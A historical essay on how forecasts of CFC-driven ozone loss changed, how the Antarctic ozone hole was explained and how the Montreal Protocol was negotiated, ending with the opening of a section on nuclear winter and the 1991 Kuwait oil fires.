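Early on, Rowland and Molina predicted that ozone would fall by 7 to 13% over a century, according to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992). The National Research Council's first report, in September 1976, gave a best estimate of about 7%, with a range from 2 to 20%. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that the Council more than doubled its estimate three years later, to 16.5%, with half of the loss expected within 30 years. Science News' *Ozone Depletion* (April 1982) carried the headline "Estimates Halved", and the Council's figure fell again in 1984.

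The Council's panels changed from one report to the next, so a series of results from a single group is more informative. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California repeated one calculation almost every year, always assuming that CFC releases would continue at the 1974 rate. *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter by Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues in a 1985 international assessment, reports the results.

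| Year | Eventual ozone loss, National Research Council | Eventual ozone loss, Livermore |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | | 14% |
| 1976 | 7.5% | |
| 1977 | | 7% |
| 1979 | 16.5% | 19% |
| 1981 | | 5% |
| 1982 | about 6% | |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% | 4% |
| 1985 | | 7% |

Most of the movement came from new laboratory measurements of reactions that involve neither CFCs nor ozone directly. The key substance was hydroxyl, OH, the same fragment of the water molecule that mattered in the bubble at Three Mile Island. Much of the chlorine in the stratosphere is locked up in hydrochloric acid, where it does no harm, and hydroxyl sets it free:

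OH + HCl → H₂O + Cl

Hydroxyl also converts nitrogen dioxide into nitric acid. This leaves less nitrogen dioxide to react with chlorine monoxide and form chlorine nitrate, another compound that holds chlorine in a form harmless to ozone. More hydroxyl in the model therefore means more active chlorine and a larger loss of ozone.

The forecast of ozone loss first fell when modellers added chlorine nitrate. It rose when chemists found that a reaction that makes hydroxyl was faster than they had thought. After 1979, new measurements showed that several reactions that use up hydroxyl were also faster than thought, and the forecast fell by more than half.

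The forecast for ozone at about 40 km hardly changed. Cicerone wrote that there was no serious doubt that chlorine does its worst damage at that height. In 1985 four models predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 62 to 64% of the ozone there, while their figures for the total loss ranged from 4.9 to 7%. Most ozone lies lower, where hydroxyl and winds matter more, and where new ozone can form when extra ultraviolet light gets through from above. Changes in this lower region were poorly understood, which made the total loss harder to predict than the loss at 40 km.

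### What the swings were evidence of

Critics used the changing numbers against the theory for years. Reason wrote in 1992 that the predictions had "fluctuated wildly" and that by 1984 the National Academy of Sciences, the Council's parent body, thought total ozone might even increase. Some models did show an increase, but only when they also included rising levels of other gases, such as methane and carbon dioxide, which offset part of the damage from CFCs.

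The revisions did not contradict the theory's two basic claims, that CFCs delivered chlorine to the stratosphere and that chlorine attacked ozone there, but they did show that the forecasters had been too sure of their numbers. The Chemical Manufacturers Association pointed out in 1981 that several of the new reaction rates fell well outside the margins of error the Academy had allowed in 1979. The criticism was fair, but it applied equally to the low figures that replaced the high ones. Cicerone said in the 1982 report that he would not be surprised if the estimates continued to oscillate, and by 1985 Livermore's figure had risen from 4% back to 7%.

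Every figure in the table lies within the 2 to 20% range the Council gave in 1976. An official who remembered that range and ignored the next eight years of revisions would have understood the uncertainty better than one who followed each new best estimate.

*Learning about ozone depletion* (Crutzen and Oppenheimer, 2008) argues that following the best estimate can be dangerous, because scientific learning can mislead policy makers when researchers combine simplified models of a complex system with limited observations. Between 1979 and 1984, a better understanding of the chemistry made the problem look smaller, but ozone over Antarctica was already falling sharply each spring and the forecasters had not noticed.

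### Why nobody could see a loss

If CFCs were destroying ozone, it was reasonable to ask why there was no sign of it. Three groups of statisticians looked for one in measurements from ground stations around the world between 1970 and 1979. They had to separate a slow trend from large natural variation, and all three found a slight increase:

| Group | Change in total ozone, 1970 to 1979 |
|---|---|
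| University of Wisconsin | +0.8 ± 1.35% |
| Princeton University | +1.7 ± 2.0% |
| DuPont, a CFC manufacturer | +1.0 ± 1.2% |

The margins cover two standard errors, so none of these increases can be distinguished from zero. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which published the results together, estimated that the method could detect a change of 1 to 2% in a decade.

Whether the records contradicted the theory depended on the version of the chemistry used. The Academy's 1979 figures implied that ozone should already have fallen by 2.1%, which is outside all three margins. The records were therefore evidence against the 1979 forecast, and they agreed with the laboratory results that were lowering it. The 1981 chemistry implied a loss to date of only 0.5 to 0.8%. That was near the edge of what the records allowed, but some of the loss would have happened before 1970, and aircraft may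 have hidden the rest. Cicerone cited a calculation that exhaust from growing air traffic had created enough ozone at lower altitudes to raise the total by about 1.5% during the 1970s.

The absence of a trend could therefore rule out a large early loss of ozone, but a small loss might have gone undetected. Molina and Rowland had also warned in 1974 that CFCs take years to drift up to the height where they break apart, so any effect would keep growing for some time after it became visible.

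### The industry's case for waiting

CFC manufacturers began studying the gases before anyone had proposed that they damage the ozone layer. In July 1972 DuPont invited its competitors to a seminar on what happened to CFCs after their release, because the world was releasing nearly a billion pounds of them a year. Fifteen companies agreed to pay for research, and by June 1985 they had funded projects worth about $16.9 million, many of them at universities.

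*Effect of Chlorofluorocarbons on the Atmosphere* (Block, Magid and Ward, 1985) summarised the companies' position. The companies agreed that the theory deserved "serious concern", but they wanted any scientific consensus to rest on convincing measurements, "not theory alone", and believed there was time to make them without significant risk to the public. In 1981 the association had said that regulators should act when the theory was established well enough for confident predictions, or when measurements showed a significant fall in ozone. It called the trend studies an early warning system.

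This was a clearer answer than Russell Alexander got in 1976 when he asked what would make the government stop preparing to vaccinate everyone against swine flu. But the second condition could be met only after much of the damage was unavoidable. At the Council's 1976 estimate of 0.1% a year, a 1 to 2% fall in ozone would take 10 to 20 years. The two main CFCs had lifetimes of 75 and 110 years, so about half of the first and more than 60% of the second would still be in the air 50 years after the last release.

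The magazine Resources reported the Council's calculation that halving releases in 1979 instead of 1977 would change the ozone loss at any later date by no more than a sixth of 1%. The Council thought two more years of measurements justified that difference. This was a good argument for a two-year delay, but the industry used it to support waiting indefinitely.

The companies had an obvious interest in the outcome, but it is hard to see its influence in their numbers. DuPont's estimate of the ozone trend fell between those of the two universities. In 1985 its model forecast an eventual loss of 4.9%, the lowest of the four models but close to the 5.3% forecast by two of the others. Dismissing the industry's science because of who paid for it would have meant rejecting some good work. The companies' interest showed more in the conclusion that there was time to wait, which depended on a judgment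 about who should bear the risk of being wrong.

### The American ban and European caution

The Council said in its 1976 report that some regulation was "almost certain to be necessary at some time" but that nobody could yet specify when or how much. Even so, within weeks the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban CFCs from hair sprays and deodorants, and the Environmental Protection Agency said it would phase out non-essential uses. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants.

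Spray cans were the obvious place to start cutting CFC releases. Deodorants, hair sprays and similar products accounted for more than half of the worldwide total, while home refrigerators, which people needed far more, accounted for less than 1%. Substitutes existed and some were cheaper, although hydrocarbon propellants catch fire and mechanical pumps spray less evenly. Consumers had already begun to switch. After bad publicity, world releases fell by about 15% between 1974 and 1975, all of it in the United States.

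Most European governments and Japan were more cautious. A British government report argued that understanding of ozone depletion was so limited that estimates like the Council's 16.5% were of "doubtful significance". The British were right about the number, which the Council cut by more than half within three years. But the same uncertainty meant the true loss could be higher than the estimate, so it was a poor reason to treat the danger as small.

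Governments on the two sides of the Atlantic had much the same science and disagreed mainly about where the burden of proof lay. For spray cans, the American position was easier to defend, because the ban would have been a sensible precaution whether the eventual ozone loss was 4% or 16%. If the theory had failed, the main harm would have been that some deodorants were worse. Refrigerants were harder to replace, so the case for restricting them depended much more on the size of the loss, and it weakened as the estimates fell after 1979. The United States could still return to the question, because a 1977 law required the Environmental Protection Agency to assess the danger and to take the Academy's advice on the science.

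### The reactions nobody had counted

In 1974 Molina and Rowland said that they had considered only reactions between gases, and that almost nothing was known about how chlorine might react on the surfaces of particles in the stratosphere. In the mid-1970s an industry-funded team at the University of Illinois tested whether chlorine nitrate and hydrochloric acid, the two compounds that store chlorine in a form harmless to ozone, react with each other on glass coated with sulphuric acid. The team found the reaction too slow to matter.

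By 1985 another industry-funded chemist, at the University of California, Riverside, was studying the same two compounds as gases. Solid surfaces seemed to speed up the reaction strongly, which made it hard to measure the reaction between the gases alone, so the chemist planned to use very large chambers to minimize the walls' influence. Solomon's *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* lists that surface reaction among the key processes behind the Antarctic ozone hole.

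## The Antarctic ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol, 1985 to 1990

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jon Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone over their station at Halley was disappearing every spring. The October average had fallen about 40% below its 1960s level, although *The Antarctic ozone hole* (Douglass, Newman and Solomon, 2014) gives the drop reported in the original paper as about 30%. Ozone returned to nearly normal later in the year. The three scientists suggested that CFCs were responsible. Their finding made the loss clear but started a new dispute over its cause, and governments negotiated a treaty on CFCs while that dispute continued.

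### Why no model had predicted it

Forecasters had expected a worldwide ozone loss of a few percent, which instruments might begin to detect in the twenty-first century. As Solomon explains, their models contained only reactions between gases. Modeled ozone loss was greatest at an altitude of about 40 km, and lower down nearly all the chlorine remained bound in hydrochloric acid and chlorine nitrate. The models included nothing that would make ozone loss over Antarctica different from loss elsewhere.

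In 1978 a researcher named Noxon published measurements showing that nitrogen dioxide falls off steeply towards the poles, which leaves less of it to bind chlorine. Solomon thinks chemists might have predicted the ozone hole if they had understood why the gas was so scarce there.

A NASA satellite also measured ozone over Antarctica every day. *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Gavin, 2017) shows that the agency's software flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone, because nobody had ever recorded less than 200. In August 1984 the staff processing the data for October 1983 noticed a large increase in flagged readings. They checked them against figures from the South Pole, the only Antarctic ground station whose data they could get quickly, which reported about 300 units. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the later treaty, gave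 the US Senate a simpler account in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), saying that NASA's computers had automatically rejected the low readings.

The NASA group had sensibly checked its surprising result against an independent measurement from the South Pole, but the observers there had read the wrong channels on their instrument, which made the satellite look faulty. By December the group trusted its own numbers enough to submit them to a conference the following August, but Farman's paper came out first.

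### Three explanations

By 1986 scientists had proposed three kinds of explanation for the ozone hole. *Complex Mission Set To Probe Origins of Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Zurer, 1987) described them in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*.

Linwood Callis, an atmospheric scientist at NASA, and a colleague attributed the ozone hole to the sun, whose activity had peaked in 1979. In their account, particles from the sun had created extra nitrogen oxides high above the poles. During the dark winter these gases sank into the stratosphere, where they lasted three or four years and destroyed ozone. If they were right, the hole would fade even if CFC use continued.

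Dynamicists, who study how air moves, thought the ozone might be moving elsewhere rather than being destroyed. Most ozone forms over the tropics, and air movements carry it towards the poles. The dynamicists argued that the large atmospheric waves driving this circulation had weakened, so less heat and ozone reached Antarctica. When the spring sun warmed the cold air there, it would rise and bring up ozone-poor air from below.

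The chlorine theory depended on clouds. In winter a ring of strong wind, the polar vortex, cuts Antarctic air off from warmer air to the north. The stratosphere inside it cools below −80 °C, which is cold enough for thin clouds to form even in very dry air. Susan Solomon, a chemist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the author of the review cited above, proposed with colleagues in 1986 that the two chlorine-storing compounds react on the cloud particles:

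HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles, which leaves less nitrogen in the air to bind the chlorine again. When the sun returns, even weak light splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms, and each one reacts with an ozone molecule and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO).

At this point the theory had a gap. In the cycle that Molina and Rowland described in 1974, a loose oxygen atom frees the chlorine so that it can attack again, but there are very few loose oxygen atoms at that height in early spring. The substitute that Solomon and colleagues first suggested was too slow to match the rapid loss in September. In 1987 Molina and a colleague showed that two molecules of chlorine monoxide could do the job together:

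ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + light → Cl + ClOO

ClOO → Cl + O₂

Both chlorine atoms can then destroy more ozone. Chemists now attribute about three quarters of the loss to this cycle and about a fifth to a similar one involving bromine.

The three theories led to different expectations about things that instruments could measure:

| | Solar activity | Air movement | Chlorine on cloud particles |
|---|---|---|---|
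| Nitrogen oxides | Very high | No particular change | Very low |
| Vertical air motion | Downward in winter | Upward in spring | No upward motion needed |
| Altitude of the loss | Near the top of the stratosphere | Lower stratosphere | Lower stratosphere, where the clouds form |
| Chlorine monoxide | Low, because nitrogen oxides lock it up | Normal | Very high |

Measurements of nitrogen oxides and of the altitude of the ozone loss could distinguish the solar theory from its rivals, which attributed the loss to air movement or to chlorine. Altitude could not distinguish those rivals from each other, so scientists had to measure which way the air was moving and how much chlorine monoxide it contained.

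### McMurdo, 1986

In August 1986 Susan Solomon led the National Ozone Expedition to McMurdo, an American research station in Antarctica. She had her own theory to defend, but four separate teams made the measurements.

Two findings each posed a serious problem for the solar theory. Solomon's team measured less nitrogen dioxide inside the hole than it had observed anywhere else in the world. Balloons launched by David Hofmann's group from the University of Wyoming showed that the ozone was disappearing between about 12 and 20 km, far below the altitude that Callis's theory required. By the following summer, almost everyone agreed that the sun had not caused the hole.

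The chlorine measurements matched the chemists' expectations. A team from the State University of New York at Stony Brook estimated that the Antarctic air contained between 0.5 and 2 parts per billion of chlorine monoxide, compared with about 0.01 at similar heights over North America. The atmosphere held only about 3 parts per billion of chlorine in total, so a large share of it was in the form that destroys ozone. Using a different method, Solomon's team detected chlorine dioxide, which nobody had found in the atmosphere before. It forms when chlorine monoxide reacts with bromine monoxide, and ordinary gas reactions were unlikely to produce it in detectable amounts.

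Hofmann's balloons also carried particle counters, which showed particles sinking. He joked that rising air could explain the hole only by "immaculate transport", in which ozone went up and everything else stayed behind.

### Why some scientists still defended air movement

The argument continued, and at a NASA meeting in June 1987 supporters of the rival theories shouted at each other. The dynamicists had several objections, some of them good.

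Jerry Mahlman, who directed NOAA's Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, replied that particles are poor tracers of air because they tend to sink through it. He also pointed out that neither side could yet calculate a hole of the right size. Mark Schoeberl of NASA noted that ozone had also fallen as far north as the southern tips of Australia and South America, where polar stratospheric clouds do not form. Sherwood Rowland answered that droplets of sulphuric acid, which occur throughout the stratosphere, might provide surfaces for the same reactions, but in 1987 this was only a suggestion.

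Ka Kit Tung, a mathematician at Clarkson University, relied on a correlation. The air had cooled wherever ozone had declined, and the places that had cooled most had lost the most ozone. Weaker waves would produce this pattern. But ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, so losing ozone would also cool the air, and the correlation was not evidence of which change came first. Later studies found little or no cooling in the Antarctic winters before the September loss, which suggests the cooling was mainly a result of the hole.

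The chemists also lost some credibility over nitrous oxide. This gas comes from the ground and becomes scarcer with height, so air that has risen should contain a lot of it and air that has sunk should contain little. The Stony Brook team first reported surprisingly little inside the hole, which seemed to be strong evidence against rising air, although nobody could explain where so much of the gas had gone. The team then re-examined its data and raised the figure. Another team's infrared measurements also gave amounts only slightly below normal, so the test no longer clearly favoured either side.

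The same team had also relied on complicated processing of a faint signal to measure chlorine monoxide, and some critics now doubted that figure too. They were right to want a second measurement. But the team had publicly corrected a result that helped its own side, which was good evidence of its honesty, and an outsider who counted the correction only against the chemists would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The chlorine monoxide figure turned out to be about right.

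### The flights of 1987

In August 1987 about 160 scientists, engineers and technicians gathered in Punta Arenas, at the southern end of Chile, to study the ozone hole with two aircraft. The ER-2, a version of the U-2 spy plane, could carry a single pilot and 14 instruments into the hole at an altitude of 20 km. The DC-8, a converted airliner, could fly twice as far but only at 12 km, so it examined the hole from below. The expedition cost about $10 million, not counting the development of the instruments.

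NASA's plan for the flights, available as NOAA's *Science Introduction*, set out beforehand which measurements would distinguish the theories. All four proposed chains of reactions by which chlorine could destroy the ozone produced chlorine monoxide, so measuring it was a high priority. Measuring gases released at the ground, including nitrous oxide, would show whether the air had come up from below or down from above.

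James Anderson and William Brune of Harvard had built an instrument that measured chlorine monoxide directly in the air the ER-2 flew through, which avoided the uncertainties of measuring it from the ground. On September 16, as the plane flew south into the hole, chlorine monoxide rose to about 500 times its normal level, and other instruments on board recorded a sharp drop in ozone in the same air.

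The timing of the ozone loss was as informative as its amount. *Studies on Ozone Destruction Expand Beyond Antarctic* (Zurer, 1988) reported that ozone was almost unchanged at the end of the polar night, then fell for about three weeks once the sun was up, precisely where chlorine monoxide was high. Weaker waves could have left Antarctica with less ozone, but they did not explain why the loss followed the boundary of the chlorine so closely. Measurements of nitrous oxide and other long-lived gases also showed that the air inside the vortex was sinking.

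Data from the flights also let chemists answer Mahlman's complaint about quantities. They calculated that, with that much chlorine monoxide in the air, nearly all the ozone at an altitude of 20 km should disappear in 40 to 60 days, which roughly matched the balloon measurements.

When the field met at Snowmass, Colorado, in May 1988, the dynamicists, who a year earlier had thought natural air movements might explain the whole loss, accepted that chlorine was responsible. They had been right that air movement mattered, because without the polar vortex the air would not get cold enough for the clouds to form. Schoeberl's observation about the lower latitudes was also sound. Two groups calculated that ozone-poor air spreading north when the vortex broke up each spring could account for the decline that satellites had measured south of 60 degrees.

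### Had the 1986 data been enough?

In her report from Snowmass, Zurer wrote that all the key data for attributing the ozone hole to chlorine had been available since the McMurdo expedition. Nine months earlier, before the flights, she had written that the same data "raised as many questions as they answered", and Robert Watson, who ran NASA's ozone research, had told her that nobody knew whether chemistry or air movement was the cause. Her later judgement resembles the hindsight bias that Fischhoff measured.

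By early 1987, an informed outsider should already have thought chlorine by far the most likely main cause. Two teams using different methods had found two chlorine compounds at levels that ordinary gas chemistry could not explain. The doubts about the Stony Brook team did not apply to the chlorine dioxide, which others had measured. The solar theory had failed two tests, and the dynamicists had found no direct sign of rising air.

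The McMurdo data could not show whether air movement caused part of the loss. All the instruments had pointed upward from one place, and the expedition had set out to test the chemistry. Adrian Tuck, the mission scientist for the 1987 flights, expected both chemistry and air movement to play a role. That gave chemists a good reason to fly into the hole, but a government did not need to know the exact share of each cause to decide whether to limit CFCs.

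### A treaty signed before the answer

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer on September 16, 1987, the same day as the ER-2 flight. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it that month. The expedition announced its first results about two weeks later.

The negotiators had chosen not to rely on the hole. Benedick recalled that most scientists then regarded it as an anomaly, because it did not fit the models and might have had a natural cause. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and the models predicted none for at least another twenty years at current emissions. The formal case for the treaty therefore rested on shifting forecasts that had been disputed since 1974. The hole still affected the politics, because it showed the public and their governments that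 ozone could collapse without warning.

European governments had been the main opponents. They accused the Americans of scare-mongering, and their doubts about the science closely matched the interests of their chemical companies. Company executives sat on official delegations, and Benedick's team once found an official European Community instruction written on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC manufacturer. The doubts could still have been right, and Benedick himself called the science speculative. But an outsider could reasonably have given less weight to doubts that a government had passed on from a manufacturer.

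The treaty froze each country's consumption of CFCs at its 1986 level from July 1989. Consumption then had to fall to 80% of that level by mid-1993 and to 50% by mid-1998. The treaty also froze consumption of halons, related bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. It would take effect in January 1989 if at least 11 countries accounting for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

The Montreal Protocol also required a reassessment of the science every four years, starting in 1990, with independent panels of experts advising the parties on whether to change the limits. This made it a staged measure, a modest first step with a built-in date and procedure for tightening or dropping it. The swine flu programme of 1976 had no such procedure. The Montreal negotiators did not specify exactly what evidence would lead to a change in the limits.

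### What the treaty was worth to the United States

Within the Reagan administration, the Environmental Protection Agency wanted strict controls, but the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees spending and regulation, was sceptical. On May 15, 1987, Thomas Moore, a member of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, circulated an estimate of what the proposed controls would cost and save. Moore's *Ozone Background Paper* (1987) counted only deaths from skin cancer in the United States, among people then alive or born by 2075.

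| Step | Deaths avoided | Value in 1987 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze and 20% cut | 992,900 | $1,328 billion |
| Further 30% cut | 78,700 | $106 billion |

The figures are based on a value of about $1.3 million for each death avoided, after discounting because many of the deaths lay far in the future. The freeze and the first cut would cost $13 billion on the highest available estimate, so the benefits were about 100 times the costs. The ratio for the further 30% cut was much smaller, but Moore thought the cut still looked worthwhile. He noted that governments would have more evidence on the science and the price of substitutes before it took effect.

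There is some reason to doubt these numbers. Moore called the benefits a lower bound because they left out cataracts, non-fatal cancers and everything unrelated to health. But he also assumed that people would not change their behaviour. If they had covered up more in stronger sunlight, the treaty would have saved fewer lives than he estimated. The projected death toll also came from models whose forecasts had risen and fallen for a decade.

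The freeze and first cut were worth their cost even if CFCs were unlikely to do the predicted harm. If the chance of that harm had been only 1 in 20, the expected benefit would still have been about $66 billion, five times the cost. The chance would have had to fall to about 1% before the expected benefit no longer exceeded the cost. Officials could see this without settling the argument between Mahlman and the chemists, and Moore's memo does not mention the Antarctic hole.

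The extent of the memo's influence is disputed. Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States led the negotiations because Americans stood to gain so much more than the costs that even acting alone would have been worthwhile, and that the economic analysis settled the dispute within the administration. Sunstein cites Benedick's book on the negotiations, which described the council's study as a major break.

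The sociologist Reiner Grundmann rejected this in a direct reply, *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012), which says that cost-benefit analysis did not play a decisive role. He credits a coalition of scientists and officials at NASA, NOAA, the Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department, who pushed for the treaty despite long resistance from the White House. American manufacturers helped because the 1978 ban on spray cans had restricted them but not their European competitors, and they wanted the same rules for everyone. Grundmann also relies on Benedick's book.

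The dates support Grundmann on one point. Moore's memo cannot explain why the Americans took up the cause, because the United States had supported international controls since 1983 and serious negotiations began in December 1986, five months before he wrote it. The memo may well explain why they did not abandon the cause when opponents within the administration tried to weaken their position in the spring of 1987. Sunstein is persuasive on this narrower claim, and Benedick, who was defending the American position at the time, thought the memo helped. The Senate also pushed for controls that year, voting 80 to 2 for an immediate freeze and a prompt cut of at least half.

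Some of Grundmann's other evidence fits Sunstein's argument better than he allows. In *Ozone and climate governance*, Grundmann (2018) stresses that five companies in four countries dominated CFC production and that cheap substitutes were becoming available. Both facts help explain why the costs were low, which is half of Sunstein's explanation. The calculation also depended on an ethical choice. In *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, DeCanio (2003) reports that officials chose to treat future generations as equal to their own, and that any reasonable comparison then overwhelmingly favoured regulation. If they had applied a high enough discount rate, deaths in the 2070s would have counted for almost nothing.

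### DuPont changes its position

DuPont, the world's largest CFC manufacturer, had dismissed the ozone theory as speculation in the 1970s. In 1986, after the discovery of the hole, it endorsed an international freeze. The company still said CFCs posed no imminent danger and described the freeze as a precaution. Later it and other producers promised to stop making CFCs.

Sunstein lists several possible motives but concludes that the reasons remain unclear. CFCs were not especially profitable, and being associated with skin cancer could damage a company's reputation. DuPont had also made progress on substitutes, which it could sell more easily if a treaty forced its competitors' customers to switch. European officials suspected that American firms had already secretly developed replacements.

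DuPont's change of position was weaker evidence than a company's argument against its own interest would normally be, because DuPont's interest may have changed too. The change also came a year before the flights, so DuPont could not have been responding to proof that chlorine had caused the hole. It did show that replacing CFCs would probably cost less than the industry had claimed, since the company that knew most about the costs was now willing to accept a limit. That mattered for the decision whatever DuPont privately thought about the chemistry.

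### From a cut to a ban

The limits agreed in Montreal soon looked too weak. In March 1988 a panel of more than 100 scientists, which Watson had assembled to check a claim from satellite data that global ozone was falling by about 1% a year, reported its findings. The satellite's instrument had degraded and exaggerated the loss. After correcting for this, the panel still found a decline of about 2.5% over the previous decade, more than the models had predicted. Wayne Evans, a Canadian government scientist, objected strongly to how the panel had discarded or adjusted records from some ground stations.

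Peter Usher of the United Nations Environment Programme explained at Snowmass why the treaty would not repair the hole. The hole was appearing with about 3 parts per billion of chlorine in the atmosphere. Even if every country obeyed the treaty, chlorine would rise to 6 or 7, because CFCs last so long that reduced emissions still add to the total. Repairing the hole would take an almost complete ban, he said. The agency moved the first scientific reassessment up from 1990 to 1989.

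Benedick also pointed out that chlorine had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 before anyone could see an effect on Antarctic ozone, and then the ozone collapsed. The manufacturers' plan to wait for a measured loss would therefore have given no warning over Antarctica until the hole was already forming.

The parties later strengthened the treaty several times. They extended it from 8 chemicals to more than 90, replaced the cuts in CFCs with a complete phase-out, and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. Every country has now ratified the treaty. Most of its effect came from the later agreements, but these might have been much harder to reach if governments had spent 1987 arguing over a full ban. Substitutes also arrived quickly and cost less than the industry had warned, which helped.

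### The ozone layer now

Chemists can calculate what would have happened without the treaty. Douglass and colleagues describe a simulation in which CFC and halon emissions grew by 3% a year, a third of the growth rate in the early 1970s. By 2060, October ozone over Antarctica had fallen below 50 Dobson units, and ozone losses were large worldwide. In a simulation with the treaty, Antarctic ozone recovered to more than 300 units by then. The preparedness paradox is weaker here than in most cases of successful prevention, because the hole still forms every spring and scientists can check the models against it.

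The recovery is slow because the main CFCs remain in the air for decades. Since about 2000, ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen roughly a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. In the 2022 assessment under the Montreal Protocol, scientists projected that if countries keep to their current policies, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next full assessment is due at the end of December 2026.

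The size of the ozone hole in a single year shows little about the trend. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, averaging about 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, and reports an estimate that it would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at the peak they reached in 2000.

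## Nuclear winter and the millennium bug, 1983 to 2000

Scientists settled the cause of the ozone hole by flying instruments into it. They could not fully test nuclear winter, the idea that smoke from burning cities would chill much of the planet, without a nuclear war. The millennium bug, a fault in how computers stored dates, was tested on January 1, 2000, but by then companies and governments had spent years repairing it. The most useful evidence in both disputes came from partial tests. For nuclear winter, it came from the smoke of burning oil wells and wildfires, and for the millennium bug, from countries and firms that had made few repairs.

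### From burning cities to freezing land

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that fires after a nuclear war could darken the sky over much of the northern hemisphere. A year later Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS, estimated the smoke's effect on temperatures in *Nuclear winter*, using models built to study volcanic eruptions. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) gives the figures for the 1983 paper's main case, a war with a total explosive force of 5,000 megatons (a megaton is a million tons of TNT).

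1. The explosions set fire to cities, forests and fuel stores, which give off about 225 million tonnes of smoke. Nearly 60% comes from cities and suburbs and about a third from wildfires.
2. Heat from the fires carries the smoke upwards. About 5% goes straight into the stratosphere, where there is no rain to wash it out. Sunlight warms the dark smoke below and can lift it further, a process called self-lofting.
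3. Winds spread the smoke around the hemisphere within one to two weeks.
4. The smoke blocks sunlight. Scientists measure this by optical depth, τ, and the share of the direct beam that gets through is e^(−τ). An optical depth of 1 lets through 37% and an optical depth of 4 only 2%. The TTAPS values ran from about 0.5 to 20, depending on the war.
5. Land in the northern hemisphere cools by as much as 35°C, to about −23°C.

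The exponential in the fourth step makes the result very sensitive to the amount of smoke. If half the smoke washes out and the optical depth falls from 4 to 2, about seven times as much direct light reaches the ground.

Sagan, an astronomer and the best-known science broadcaster in America, immediately drew a political conclusion, arguing in *Foreign Affairs* that the nuclear powers had to cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their existing size (Sagan, 1983). He also raised the possibility of human extinction.

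### Thompson and Schneider's smaller estimate

The TTAPS model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds and no oceans. The group knew this was a weakness and said warmth from the sea might make the cooling inland about 30% smaller. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, used a three-dimensional model that included seasons, moving air and rain. In *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986), they estimated the cooling after a summer war at very roughly 10 to 15°C, lasting weeks, and compared it to autumn. They thought a drop of that size in July would still ruin harvests across the hemisphere.

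Their result was fairly close to the National Research Council's 1985 estimate of a 10 to 20°C cooling from 180 million tonnes of smoke. But the Council's figures for smoke ranged from 20 to 650 million tonnes across all the wars it considered. *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (1986) found that published estimates allowed for either fairly minor or massive effects on climate.

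Critics took the smaller cooling as a refutation. Seitz (1986) declared the theory dead in a *Wall Street Journal* article, *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, and quoted Sagan's own rule that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence. The climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote that the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity", a remark that *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) repeats with approval. The critics' complaint about overconfidence was fair. Talk of extinction went well beyond what a one-column model could support, and by 1990 the TTAPS group had lowered its estimate of the cooling, as Browne (1990) reported in *Nuclear winter theorists pull back*. But a cooling of 15°C, rather than the 35°C forecast earlier, would still cause a famine.

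The dispute changed little in American policy. According to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), Congress ordered the Defense Department to review the research, and the department replied in 1985 that the possibility of nuclear winter only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, which it was already trying to do through deterrence. It rejected the idea that fear of nuclear winter alone would deter the Soviet Union. Interest faded when the Cold War ended.

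### Kuwait's burning wells, 1991

In January 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces began setting fire to oil wells in Kuwait. On January 22, on the television programme *Nightline*, Sagan compared the likely effects to those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which led to a "year without a summer" and crop failures in Europe and North America. Discover (1992) quotes his view that suffering on that scale "seems to be in the cards" for South Asia. If smoke cooled the Tibetan plateau by even a couple of degrees, the rising air that draws monsoon rain in from the ocean might fail.

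Fred Singer, an atmospheric physicist who debated Sagan on the programme, expected the smoke to rise about 3,000 feet (0.9 km) and rain to remove it within three to five days. Within months, several aircraft had taken measurements that could test the two men's forecasts.

In *Scientists fear crop damage from oil fire* (Roylance, 1991), some scientists said that a disaster like the one Sagan described would need fires at hundreds of wells. By the end of February, more than 600 fires were burning. In *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, Hobbs and Radke describe flying two aircraft through the smoke between May 16 and June 12, when the fires were consuming about 4.6 million barrels of oil a day. Even after the smoke had travelled 1,600 km, they found none above about 6 km, well below the stratosphere, which begins at about 13 km there.

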